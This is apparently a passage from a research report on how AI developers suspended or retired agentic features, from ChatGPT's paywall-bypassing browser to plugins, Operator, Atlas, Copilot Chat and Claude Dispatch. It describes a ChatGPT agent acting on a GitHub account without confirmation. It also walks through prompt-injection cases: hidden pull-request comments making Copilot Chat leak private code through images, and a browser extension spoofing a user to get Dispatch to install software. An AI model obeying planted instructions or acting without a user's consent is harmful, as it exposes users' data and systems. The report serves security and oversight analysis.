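But it is unclear what was new in the update OpenAI presented in September, because it had already written in March 2023 that its browser used the name ChatGPT-User and obeyed robots.txt. On 29 March, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Bot* (2023) told site owners how to use this to block the browser. In the forum thread *Model: Web Browsing almost always says "click failed"*, subscribers blamed the browser's frequent failures on its obedience to robots.txt.

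One explanation, which Jeffrey mentions as a theory, is that ChatGPT sometimes read copies that Bing had stored for ranking search results instead of visiting the site. If so, a publisher's instructions to ChatGPT-User might never have applied, and OpenAI would have had to change how it obtained the text. A reader of Jeffrey's article offered a simpler explanation. Some sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on a script in the visitor's browser to hide it. The reader had found that The Atlantic's articles appeared in full with scripts turned off. ChatGPT's text-only browser might never have run the script.

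If the second explanation is right, obeying robots.txt did not fix the fault. A publisher could avoid it by using robots.txt to block ChatGPT, but the file cannot mark a page as subscriber-only. Microsoft's flag dealt with subscriber-only pages more directly. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not mention paywalls when it restored browsing. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* found that two later AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, could also read articles hidden in this way. Outlets that withhold the text until the reader has logged in did not have this problem.

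OpenAI has since weakened its promise about robots.txt. Its current documentation for site owners says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person has asked for the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) reported the new wording on 9 December. Owners can still use separate robots.txt entries to keep their pages out of ChatGPT's search results and OpenAI's training data.

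### Bing Chat and Bard stayed online

Microsoft and Google did not suspend browsing in their own chatbots. Bing Chat and Google's Bard could both still search the web on 4 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends ChatGPT browsing feature over alleged paywall bypass concerns* (2023), and both had web access when Lazzaro wrote about them in early October.

Microsoft had a reason to carry on, since it said it already had a safeguard. It had encountered the problem months earlier, in February 2023, when Bing's new chatbot summarised a Wall Street Journal column normally limited to subscribers, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A Microsoft spokeswoman replied that Bing used only what publishers made available to it, including paywalled articles from publishers that had agreements with Microsoft's news service. A critic later pointed out that publishers had opened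 their articles to Bing for search and might not want a chatbot to use them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Working On Content Controls For Bing Search vs Bing Chat* reports that a Microsoft employee answered that the company was working on it.

The safeguard depended on publishers marking their pages, and Microsoft's own statement is the only evidence that it worked. Still, if Microsoft believed it had already fixed the fault, it had no reason to suspend its product over it.

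Google's case is harder to assess because SiliconANGLE gave no example when it wrote that Bard had "no issues browsing the web and bypassing paywalls". If that was accurate, Bard had the same fault and Google left it running. In the week that ChatGPT's browsing returned, Google announced Google-Extended, a control for publishers. As Lazzaro describes it, this let them keep their pages out of Google's training data, which is separate from whether a chatbot can read an article on request.

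None of this is good evidence that rival developers cannot coordinate. A fair test would need several companies that knew they had the same fault and tried to agree on a response. Microsoft said it did not have the fault, and there is no sign that anyone asked Google to act. The only documented contact between companies was the Bing chief's offer to warn OpenAI. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and supplied the search results for ChatGPT's browser, so the two were already working together on the product. His offer therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI and Google would have warned each other.

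OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage by suspending browsing. Bard was free, and Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, the model ChatGPT subscribers paid $20 a month to use. SiliconANGLE predicted that the longer the suspension lasted, the more subscribers would look elsewhere. OpenAI kept browsing off for twelve weeks. It has not published how many subscribers it lost, if any.

### Why OpenAI suspended it

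OpenAI said that it wanted to "do right by content owners", but few commentators took this at face value. The most detailed criticism, The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification*, argued that publishers earn money from everything on their sites, and that a chatbot that summarises free articles without sending readers to them does far more damage than one that occasionally copies a paid article. It said that OpenAI had accepted the larger harm as part of its business, and that breaching a paywall was only a more obvious violation. It concluded that the suspension protected OpenAI's reputation and that the company was presenting it as a favour to publishers.

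Others suspected that OpenAI feared lawsuits. Jeffrey thought it had to fix the fault or risk being sued, and Search Engine Journal raised the same possibility alongside more generous ones. SiliconANGLE found the decision strange because free services such as archive.today already let anyone read many paywalled articles, so disabling browsing would do little to protect publishers.

That last argument is a weak defence of the feature, because a company is not obliged to sell a way round paywalls just because other ways exist. The Decoder's point is stronger, but concern for publishers and concern for itself would each have led OpenAI to suspend the feature, and it could have had both.

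OpenAI left plugins that read web pages running, which is better evidence of its motives. If it had mainly wanted to protect publishers, it would probably have checked those plugins too, or at least mentioned them. A company worried about its own liability would start with the browser that it built and ran itself. Concern about liability fits what happened in July somewhat better, although the unexplained disappearance of Link Reader a month later leaves room for the first explanation. OpenAI may also have thought that the plugins' makers were responsible for their own products.

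Whatever its motive, OpenAI had little to lose by suspending browsing. The feature was an optional beta, and OpenAI had told subscribers to expect changes. "This is why we started with a beta", it wrote on Twitter after suspending it. Many subscribers already had a low opinion of browsing, and users had complained since May that it was slow and unreliable, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI disables "Browse with Bing" feature for ChatGPT* (2023). Outside developers could not yet build ChatGPT's plugins into their own products, so no other company's software stopped working.

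Some subscribers demanded refunds on OpenAI's forum, and a few said they had signed up specifically for browsing. The case was unusual because the fault harmed publishers and benefited OpenAI's paying customers. Those customers were therefore unlikely to demand the suspension, and OpenAI had to act against their wishes. But the fault also put no subscriber in danger while the company decided what to do, so a week's delay did little harm to its own users.

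O'Brien and colleagues' worry about hesitant developers hardly applied here, because browsing had been in general beta for only seven weeks when OpenAI disabled it, and few businesses can have depended on it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August, while browsing was still off. If the fault had come to light that autumn, the company would have had to take browsing away from corporate customers too.

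## ChatGPT plugins, Operator and Atlas, retired with notice

OpenAI left third-party plugins running when it suspended browsing in July 2023, but shut them down permanently nine months later. It has since closed two more agentic products, the browser agent Operator in 2025 and the Atlas browser in 2026. Each time, it told users in advance and already had a replacement.

### How a plugin worked

To connect its service to ChatGPT, a plugin's maker gave OpenAI two files. One was a specification of the requests the service accepted. The other, called the manifest, contained the plugin's name, the address of the specification, a setting for whether users had to sign in, and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. In OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list plugin, the description for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

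Users could enable up to three plugins in a conversation, and ChatGPT's software then added the plugins' descriptions to the model's input. If a user asked to add "buy milk" to a to-do list, the model could generate a tool call in the format the specification required, and the plugin maker's service would answer it. Plugins that handled private data, such as a user's code, also required the user to sign in and approve the connection. ChatGPT then received an access token to send with its requests. Because all of this ran on servers, OpenAI or the plugin's maker could shut off a plugin without anyone having to update an app.

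Twelve companies had plugins ready when OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. They included the travel sites Expedia and KAYAK, the grocery service Instacart, the calculation software maker Wolfram, and Zapier, which links other companies' apps. OpenAI counted its own browser and code interpreter as plugins too. By August the plugin store had more than 800 plugins, according to Search Engine Journal.

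### Five months of winding down

On 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people can build without code by combining instructions, reference material and tools. The same day, OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen, which made them much harder to reach, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*.

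Developers had to work out what this meant. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Are plugins no longer available?*, one asked whether the store was "officially done". Another had found a short passage in the technical documentation where OpenAI wrote that a coming GPT marketplace would replace the store. A third, who built plugins for clients, wanted the store to stay open until the marketplace opened. OpenAI confirmed the next day that plugins would continue for the time being, according to Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, hinted that plugins would eventually become part of GPTs.

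Just before Christmas, OpenAI emailed plugin developers asking them to turn their plugins into GPTs. Several posted "RIP Plugins" in response, and Kilpatrick told one of them that plugins "aren't going away yet". On 10 January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store and began selling ChatGPT Team, a plan for small organisations. A subscriber who upgraded to Team found no way to add or manage plugins. The subscriber wrote in *Plugins not available on Team plan* that OpenAI's upgrade warnings had covered GPTs and custom instructions but not plugins.

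OpenAI then set two closing dates. From 19 March, users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them, and on 9 April existing plugin conversations would end. The length of notice is uncertain because the date of the announcement is unclear. The announcement mentioned the GPT Store as already open, so it came no earlier than 10 January. Zapier gave its own users the dates in a notice that described 1 March as still to come, so OpenAI had announced them by then. Plugin users therefore had 18 to 69 days' notice of the first date and 39 to 90 days' notice of the second. Users who inferred that plugins would be retired when they left the home screen had 134 days before the first date.

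In its notice, Zapier also said that new conversations with its plugin would end on 1 March, but further down it repeated OpenAI's date of 19 March. If the earlier date was not a mistake, Zapier planned to end new conversations with its plugin 18 days before OpenAI ended them for all plugins.

### Three more weeks for existing conversations

OpenAI did not explain why it let existing conversations continue for 21 days, but it probably did so because people had unfinished work in them. Someone who had spent days going through documents with a PDF-reading plugin, for example, might want to finish or at least copy out the results. Closing off new conversations first also meant that the number of people using plugins could only fall before the final date.

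This is the "no new runs" setting of a feature flag, applied to conversations. But an agent's run ends when its task is done, while a ChatGPT conversation can continue for as long as the user keeps typing. A subscriber who started one on 18 March could have spent the three weeks until 9 April finishing old work, but could also have requested new tasks, including new actions in an outside account.

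OpenAI could let open plugin conversations continue for three weeks because it did not regard plugins as dangerous. If plugins had been leaking private data, the leaks could have continued in every one of those conversations.

OpenAI may have removed the settings menu for enabling plugins before the service ended. In a forum thread headed *In my Settings menu is no Beta features. Its 6.4.2024* (2024), apparently from 6 April, a paying subscriber complained that the menu had gone. If that date is right, old plugin conversations still had three days to run, so OpenAI could evidently control the menu and the conversations separately, as a gradual closure requires.

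### Why OpenAI closed the plugin store

OpenAI attributed the decision to the "adoption of GPTs by both users and builders", in a statement that KnowTechie quotes. OpenAI said the plugin store had a little more than 1,000 plugins, while the GPT Store already had hundreds of thousands of GPTs. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* (2024) puts the number of GPTs at more than three million, which probably includes GPTs that people made for themselves and never listed.

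Either way, the comparison makes GPTs look better than it should. A subscriber could make one by typing a paragraph of instructions, whereas a plugin needed a working web service, and many developers waited months for OpenAI to invite them to build one. A fairer measure would be how many people used plugins each week, or how many GPTs called an outside service, but OpenAI gave neither figure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been blunter in an interview with the company Human Loop. Gizmodo reports that he said plugins "don't have product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted the product as it stood. OpenAI later asked Human Loop to take its article down. His remark fits the official account, since a company has little reason to keep a plugin store that few customers use.

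Gizmodo also suggested that OpenAI preferred GPTs partly because of security concerns about plugins. That is possible, but OpenAI did not give it as a reason. GPTs would also have been an odd fix, because they too could call outside services.

### GPT actions kept the outside calls

The part of a GPT that does this is called an action. Like a plugin, it sends requests to another company's service and passes the reply to the model. OpenAI told plugin developers in its December email that much of the setup was similar. Marcelo Arias, who had published some of the first plugins, told Techopedia that plugins had "become the actions component of every GPT". He thought a software developer could easily convert a plugin into an action.

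Users lost the ability to decide which tools to combine, because the maker of a GPT chooses its actions in advance. One subscriber, quoted by Techopedia, used several plugins together every day to read PDFs, search the web, analyse code and draw diagrams. He wrote that none was much use alone but that together they were "amazing". He asked on OpenAI's forum whether GPTs could do the same, and OpenAI did not reply. The company claimed that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, which is hard to reconcile with his experience.

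Another forum member answered that combining tools from different makers had been powerful but also "unpredictable and uncontrollable", and that some combinations might lead a model to behave in unintended ways. He added that he did not know whether this had influenced OpenAI. If it had, the move to GPTs would count as a partial restriction on combining tools, presented as a retirement, but there is no evidence that OpenAI intended such a restriction.

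Businesses can stop GPTs built within their organisation from calling outside services through actions. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that the owner of an organisation's account can list the web domains that its GPTs' actions may contact. If the list is empty, no actions are allowed, but employees can still use the GPTs. OpenAI's closure of the plugin store did not remove the ability to call outside services for anyone who moved to a GPT.

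OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. It announced the plan on 11 September 2026, and most affected Enterprise customers will lose them on 11 December, 91 days later. Government workspaces and customers with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. The replacement, a different product that reuses the name "plugin", bundles instructions, files and connected apps. According to Pickaxe, a vendor with an interest in attracting GPT builders, the migration carries over instructions and connected apps, but builders must recreate custom actions separately. Some GPTs whose makers have lost interest will probably never get their actions back and so will lose the ability to call outside services through them, although any builder can avoid this by recreating the actions.

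### Security flaws and the removal of single plugins

Before launching ChatGPT plugins, OpenAI had testers attack the system. They found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. OpenAI cited these findings as one reason for releasing plugins gradually.

Outside researchers found further problems. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner catalogued possible attacks, tested the catalogue against ChatGPT's plugins and revised it based on the results. They argued that a platform can't assume plugins are trustworthy, because anyone may have written them. Plugins also communicate with the model in ordinary language, which can be misread. Both weaknesses are part of the design, so removing any one plugin wouldn't fix them.

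Other flaws had specific fixes. In June 2023, researchers at Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, found that ChatGPT's process for installing plugins could have let an attacker install a malicious plugin on someone else's account, according to TechTarget. They also found weaknesses in how some plugins, and a toolkit that many plugin makers used, checked who was signing in. An attacker could have used these weaknesses to get into a victim's accounts on other services, including GitHub, where programmers store their code. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* reports that the researchers told OpenAI in July and the plugin makers in September.

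Salt Security (2024) published the findings on 13 March 2024, six days before OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations. By then OpenAI and the plugin makers had fixed all the flaws, and Salt Security had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. It did not report that OpenAI had removed any of the affected plugins, and it warned that GPTs posed similar risks. OpenAI had known about its own security flaws for about eight months and had kept the plugin store open, so the flaws may not be why it closed the store, despite the timing.

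OpenAI removed at least one plugin over a security problem. Chat with Code could act on a user's GitHub account, and the security blog Embrace The Red had shown that hidden instructions in a web page could make ChatGPT misuse that access without asking the user. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted something to GitHub by itself, apparently by accident, while the Chat with Code and Link Reader plugins were enabled. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours later, according to the blog's post *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. OpenAI said the plugin broke its policy by not asking users for confirmation.

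OpenAI removed the plugin within a few hours, compared with the seven days or more it took to act on browsing, and every other plugin kept working. Those hours, however, are counted from the publicity. The blog had already described the flaw in an earlier post, but that warning did not prompt OpenAI to remove the plugin, even though it could do so within hours.

Embrace The Red pointed out that other plugins with the same weakness stayed available. The fault lay partly in the platform, which did not make plugins ask users before acting, so removing one plugin did not fix the problem for the others. The blog called for OpenAI to add that protection for all plugins. Removing the plugin from ChatGPT presumably also left its own service with any GitHub access users had granted, until they or GitHub revoked it.

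Other plugins disappeared from the store for unknown reasons. When Noteable, a plugin for data analysis, disappeared, one user guessed in *Why one of the best analytical plugin such as Noteable* that its maker had updated it and OpenAI had to approve it again. Another suspected that it competed with OpenAI's code interpreter. Developers did find that changing a plugin's manifest could get it delisted automatically. A plugin's disappearance is therefore weak evidence of a security decision unless OpenAI gave a reason, as it did with Chat with Code.

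### Operator, January to August 2025

Through plugins, ChatGPT could use only the services of companies that had built one. Operator, which OpenAI launched on 23 January 2025, could use almost any website without a special connection, because it worked from pictures of the page. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it was a research preview at its own web address, available at first only to subscribers to the expensive Pro plan in the United States. Its browser ran remotely, and users could take over at any point or run several tasks at once.

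OpenAI built Operator with a second model that monitored for suspicious behaviour and could pause a task. The company could also withdraw access from people who repeatedly misused the product, but it needed neither control to retire Operator.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and for editing files. The same day, it announced that the separate Operator site would close "in the coming weeks", but gave no date. The site closed in August, so users had between 15 and 45 days' notice. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what would happen to tasks still running when the site closed.

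By the time OpenAI closed Operator, far more people could use an OpenAI browser agent than when Operator launched. ChatGPT agent was open to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers from its first day, and OpenAI extended it to Enterprise and Edu customers on 8 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

### Atlas, October 2025 to August 2026

Atlas lasted longer, 292 days from its launch on 21 October 2025. Unlike plugins and Operator, it was a program that people installed, and it ran only on Macs. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, giving users 31 days' notice. An OpenAI post quoted in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser* initially described this as only a "current targeted date", but OpenAI kept to it.

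Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, called the closure a reshuffle more than a retreat from browsing. OpenAI was merging Atlas, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex into one desktop app with a built-in browser that could visit sites, log in to accounts and download files. Agents could also work in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is shutting down its AI browser* reports that OpenAI offered an extension for people who preferred to stay in Google Chrome.

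Bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history did not move to the new app automatically, but users could export their saved passwords and cookies to it, according to OpenAI's release notes. Users who moved their cookies might not have had to log in again before an agent could work in the same accounts. A company trying to cut off an agent's access would instead end the logged-in sessions.

OpenAI kept expanding its browser agents after Atlas closed. On 25 August it let Plus and Pro subscribers use ChatGPT to complete tasks on websites that require a login, through the browser on OpenAI's servers. On 31 August it made the Chrome extension available in four more browsers.

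OpenAI has not explained how it made installed copies of Atlas stop working. It could have had its servers reject requests from those copies, or included a shutoff date in an update during the final month. The method makes little difference in a planned retirement, but it would matter in an emergency.

### How much notice users had

OpenAI gives longer notice to people who build on its products. On 3 June 2026 it announced that it would shut down Agent Builder, a tool other developers use to build agents, on 30 November (OpenAI's *Deprecations*). It directed them to two replacements.

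| What ended | Notice given | Closing date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversations with plugins | 10 January to 1 March 2024 | 19 March 2024 | 18 to 69 |
| Existing conversations with plugins | 10 January to 1 March 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 39 to 90 |
| Operator | 17 July 2025 | August 2025 | 15 to 45 |
| Atlas | 9 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 31 |
| Custom GPTs, most affected Enterprise customers | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 91 |
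| Agent Builder | 3 June 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 180 |

Someone who used Atlas for shopping could switch to another browser in an afternoon, but a business that had built a customer service agent with Agent Builder had to rebuild and test it. The length of notice seems to depend on how much work customers have to do, rather than on how long OpenAI needs to switch something off.

OpenAI has also postponed some planned changes. In August 2025 it announced that it would retire Standard Voice, an older way of talking to ChatGPT, in 30 days. On 9 September it postponed the retirement because some users were attached to the feature. It first planned to stop Enterprise customers from creating custom GPTs on 25 September 2026, according to Pickaxe, but did not do so until 26 October.

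### Ending a product and withdrawing an ability

These closures are some evidence that a developer can take an agent's abilities away. OpenAI had to stop plugins from making outside calls in conversations where they had worked the day before, and to retire Atlas it had to disable a program on other people's computers. A developer would also need to do these things in an emergency.

After each of the three products closed, ChatGPT subscribers could still use OpenAI's models to act on outside services or websites. After plugins closed on 9 April 2024, they could open a GPT and have it call an outside service through an action. After Operator closed, they could select agent mode in ChatGPT and have it fill in the same forms. After Atlas closed on 9 August 2026, they could use the desktop app for much of what they had done in Atlas.

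The closures were also easy tests of OpenAI's ability to switch off an agentic feature. OpenAI had given weeks of warning, so many users had presumably left before the last day and few tasks would have been in progress. Nobody was attacking the system, and OpenAI could have postponed the date with little disruption if something had gone wrong. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault while many people are using a feature has none of these advantages.

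Although the browsing suspension and the removal of Chat with Code were small, they are better evidence because OpenAI acted within days or hours, offered no replacement of its own, and took away features people were still using. Even so, other plugins could read the web during the suspension. By the end of August 2026 there were more such routes, and to stop ChatGPT's agents from using websites, OpenAI would have had to switch off the desktop app's browser, the browser on its own servers and the extension for other browsers at the same time.

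## Copilot Chat images and Claude Dispatch, two responses to security reports

OpenAI chose when to close plugins, Operator and Atlas, with no known emergency. GitHub and Anthropic had less freedom in the next two cases, because a security researcher had privately reported a flaw in a live feature to each company. Researchers usually report privately so that the company can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, switched off images in its assistant, Copilot Chat, in response in August 2025. Anthropic received a report about Claude Dispatch in May 2026 and is due to start closing the feature on 7 December. It has not publicly linked the closure to the report.

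### How an image can leak private code

Copilot Chat answers questions about code and can read whatever the person asking can read, including private projects. It also reads text by strangers. Anyone who proposes a change to a public project on GitHub can attach a description, which can include comments that don't appear on the page. Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that Copilot Chat would follow instructions in these hidden comments, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read while working for someone else.

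To steal data this way, the attacker also needs a way to get it out, and images can provide one. When a chat window displays an image, the user's browser requests it from a server, and the request can carry information to whoever runs that server. The user doesn't have to click anything. Willison explained in *GitHub Copilot Chat* in June 2024 that any chat tool that combines private data, untrusted text and images loaded this way has the weakness. Willison had already recorded examples in ChatGPT, Google's Bard and NotebookLM, Amazon Q and Writer.com.

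Displaying images in Copilot Chat gave the model an unintended way to send information outside the conversation. Switching it off therefore had the same purpose as withdrawing a tool, although image display would not normally count as an agentic feature, since the model makes no tool call.

GitHub had already tried a narrower restriction. In 2024 it fixed a similar leak in Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code by blocking images from untrusted domains. GitHub's website similarly allowed pages to load images only from GitHub's own addresses. But GitHub also runs a service that fetches outside images for users, and Mayraz found a way to leak data through it. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, the tests extracted the description of an undisclosed security hole from a private project. Legit Security rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale.

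These were demonstrations by a researcher. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies the case as an incident that led to "a security breach risk and potential harm". That description would fit a successful demonstration even if no attacker ever used the flaw.

### GitHub switches off images

Mayraz reported the flaw in June 2025 through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to companies. On 14 August GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat completely. It also blocked the use of its image service to leak data, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. Nudge Security says the flaw was made public on 8 October, 55 days after the fix.

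GitHub took between 45 and 74 days to act; the exact number is unknown because the day of the report is not public. GitHub's only known statement, relayed by Legit Security, is that it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August. It has not explained how long it spent confirming the report, choosing a remedy or putting it into effect. People used Copilot Chat on GitHub's own website, so GitHub could presumably make the change without anyone installing an update.

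The attack worked only if the attacker's text reached the model, the model had access to private data, and the data left without the user noticing. Removing images closed the leak by preventing the last of these. GitHub could instead have stopped Copilot Chat from reading strangers' contributions or its users' private code, but people use the assistant largely to ask about those things. It didn't need images to answer them, and after 14 August it could still read a proposed change and explain it in text.

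Mayraz had also used hidden instructions to make Copilot Chat recommend a malicious software package, and to make it offer a link that would send private data to the attacker if the user clicked on it. Disabling images prevents neither attack, though both are harder to carry out because the victim has to do something. GitHub's narrow restriction removed a way to send out private data without the user noticing. Legit Security does not report that GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from reading hidden comments, so the model may have remained as easy to mislead as before.

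### The flaw in Dispatch

Dispatch is part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks. The user sends a request from a phone, and an agent on the user's computer carries it out using the files, apps and connected services available there. The agent can split the request into several tasks and run each separately. A journalist at Fortune (2026) used Dispatch to prepare for a meeting when lunch was running over, and to find a lost file.

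If a task needs permission, for example to run a command, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software refuses the request if nobody answers within ten minutes. This protects the user only if nobody else can answer.

Forever Security, a browser and AI agent security company, found that someone other than the user could give Dispatch instructions. Weizman writes in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch accepted instructions from anyone signed in to the Claude website, as well as from the phone app. Many browser extensions, which are small add-on programs, have permission to read and operate the pages a user visits. An extension that could control the Claude website could send Dispatch instructions in the user's name and approve the agent's requests for permission.

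In the demonstration, Claude hesitated to install unfamiliar software but went ahead after a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. The software then opened the computer's calculator, a harmless way to prove that an extension could run a program outside the browser. The extension and the agent could also be on different computers signed in to the same account, so a malicious extension on someone's home computer could reach a work laptop.

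Forever Security sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in making the flaw look as serious as possible. In its article, the company argues that businesses need to control browser extensions and AI agents, and invites readers to book a product demonstration. But Weizman reports that Anthropic acknowledged the flaw as valid, and the calculator is a concrete result.

The attack works only if the victim already has a malicious extension that can control the Claude website. Weizman concedes that this is "already a serious compromise", because the extension could read private pages and act through accounts the user is logged in to. Dispatch let such an attacker move from the browser to the whole computer, and possibly to a second one.

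### At least 207 days from report to closure

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. On 23 August, Anthropic's help page for Dispatch, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, still offered the feature to all Pro and Max subscribers. By 30 October, Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users and told existing ones that they could keep using it "for now". This kept more people from being exposed but did not protect existing users.

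According to Weizman, Anthropic had said it would retire Dispatch, with a target of the end of October. Weizman published the flaw on 4 November, 174 days after reporting it, and wrote that attackers could still exploit it. *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on 30 November that it would close Dispatch in stages from 7 December.

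| | Copilot Chat | Claude Dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | June 2025 | 14 May 2026 |
| Feature removed | 14 August 2025 | In stages from 7 December 2026 |
| Researcher publishes | 8 October 2025 | 4 November 2026 |
| Days from report to removal | 45 to 74 | At least 207 |
| Publication | 55 days after removal | 33 days before removal begins |

The figure of 207 days is correct only if Anthropic does not repair the flaw before 7 December. Accounts that close later will have been exposed for longer. If Anthropic had met its original target, the flaw would still have been open for about 170 days.

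Anthropic learned of the flaw on 14 May at the latest, when it received the report. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before the software had to switch anything off, while Anthropic was confirming the flaw, deciding how to respond, building replacements or waiting for a suitable date. A faster off switch would have saved very little time.

By the time the Copilot Chat flaw was made public in October 2025, attackers could no longer use it, but those who read about Dispatch had at least 33 days to exploit it. On 6 November, *Forever Security Showed a Browser Extension Could Use Claude Dispatch* (Duggan, 2026) advised teams to turn Dispatch off themselves until Anthropic confirmed its retirement. Duggan's company also sells security services, but the advice was easy to follow. Dispatch works only while the computer is awake and the Claude Desktop app is open, so a worried user could quit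 the app.

But until 4 November, users had no particular reason to do so. The help page gave a general warning that a manipulated instruction could lead to actions "difficult or impossible to undo", and advised people to know how to disconnect. The August and October versions did not mention the flaw. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alerting attackers, a common reason for not disclosing a flaw, but customers who did not know about it could not weigh the risk.

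### What users lose, and what replaces it

*Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Anthropic's help page now describes the closure but gives no calendar date. Each account gets a notice inside Dispatch seven days before the feature closes for that account. Everything works as before until the closure. After that, users can't send Dispatch messages or pair a new phone, and the feature disappears from the desktop app and the website. They can still read the old conversation on their phones.

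Seven days is much shorter than the 31 days OpenAI gave Atlas users, but Anthropic lets people export their Dispatch conversation, memory and list of scheduled tasks for at least 30 days after the notice. These records are on the user's own computer. Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers can copy them into a Claude project, which uploads them to Anthropic, or download them as a file. Januschewsky points out that uploading the conversation may raise questions under European privacy law if it contains customers' data.

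Anthropic offers three replacements for Dispatch. For work with files on the user's computer, it recommends a new version of Claude's projects, which are shared spaces for related work. For programming, it recommends Remote Control, which lets a user steer a Claude Code session on their computer from a phone. For everything else, it recommends Cowork in the cloud, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic acknowledges that projects and Cowork are not one-to-one replacements.

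Scheduled tasks are the most likely to cause trouble. A user might have told Claude in the spring to compile a report every Friday and since forgotten about it. If the task runs on the user's computer, it stops when Dispatch ends, and the report no longer arrives. Tasks in the cloud continue. Exporting the task list doesn't restart anything, so users have to set up each stopped task again.

### Was the flaw the reason?

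Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly why it is retiring Dispatch, and its *Release notes* for November 2026 do not list the closure.

Some evidence suggests that the flaw led to Dispatch's retirement. Anthropic told the researchers about the retirement after they had reported the flaw, and stopped admitting new users at some point between 101 and 169 days after the report. If Anthropic had already decided to end Dispatch because of the flaw, closing it to new users first would have been a sensible step.

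A change in product strategy explains the same events at least as well. On 16 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was merging Cowork with ordinary chat. A day later, it released the new version of projects as a beta (*Projects redesigned*, 2026). A separate Dispatch conversation would have been awkward in the merged product. Companies also tend to stop admitting new users to anything they plan to replace.

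Anthropic's other releases that month make the second explanation somewhat more likely. On 20 November it extended computer use, which lets Claude operate apps on a person's screen, to Team and Enterprise customers, who can start it from the website or a phone if computer access is on. On 30 November, the day it emailed Dispatch users, it brought the new projects to the same customers. Anthropic would probably not have done this if it had concluded that no website should be able to direct an agent on someone's computer.

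The flaw could still have affected the decision. If Anthropic already expected to replace Dispatch in the autumn, its engineers might have seen little point in rebuilding how the feature checked instructions, and retired it instead. That saves work but leaves users exposed until the replacement is ready. Product schedules also slip more easily than emergency repairs, and Dispatch's slipped by at least 37 days.

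The response was also slow for Claude for Chrome, a related browser extension, which suggests that a planned retirement isn't the only possible cause of delay. According to TechRadar, the company Manifold Security reported two flaws in the extension on 21 May 2026, and the report was acknowledged the next day. Manifold Security found both flaws still present in a version released on 7 July, 47 days after the report, even though the extension had been updated eight times. The Dispatch flaw had been open for a similar time by then, and GitHub had taken about as long to act on the flaw in its own product.

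### What a quick suspension would have cost

Anthropic could have switched Dispatch off in May and promised to bring it back, as OpenAI did with browsing. The software seems unlikely to have prevented this. The agent runs on the user's computer, but requests from a phone must reach it over the internet, and Anthropic operates both the apps and the model. Its plan to close each account on a separate date also requires some control over individual accounts, although it might have built that control only in the autumn.

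In March, version 1.1.9310 of the Claude desktop app left Dispatch unable to show replies, while ordinary Cowork sessions kept working. Anthropic released a corrected version in about four hours, according to IsDown's *Dispatch sessions not responding in Claude Desktop* (2026). Some people would have installed it later, and repairing a broken feature is easier than redesigning its rules for whom to trust. But the episode suggests that Anthropic can change the app quickly, and it shows that Dispatch could be out of action without stopping the rest of Cowork.

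Suspending Dispatch would have disrupted users more. Januschewsky sent tasks from a phone to an office computer almost every day from the spring, and describes Dispatch as more a habit than a feature. People who rely on an agent this way are often away from their desks when they need it, so they would be least able to do the work themselves if it were suddenly suspended. Scheduled tasks might have stopped for days before anyone noticed.

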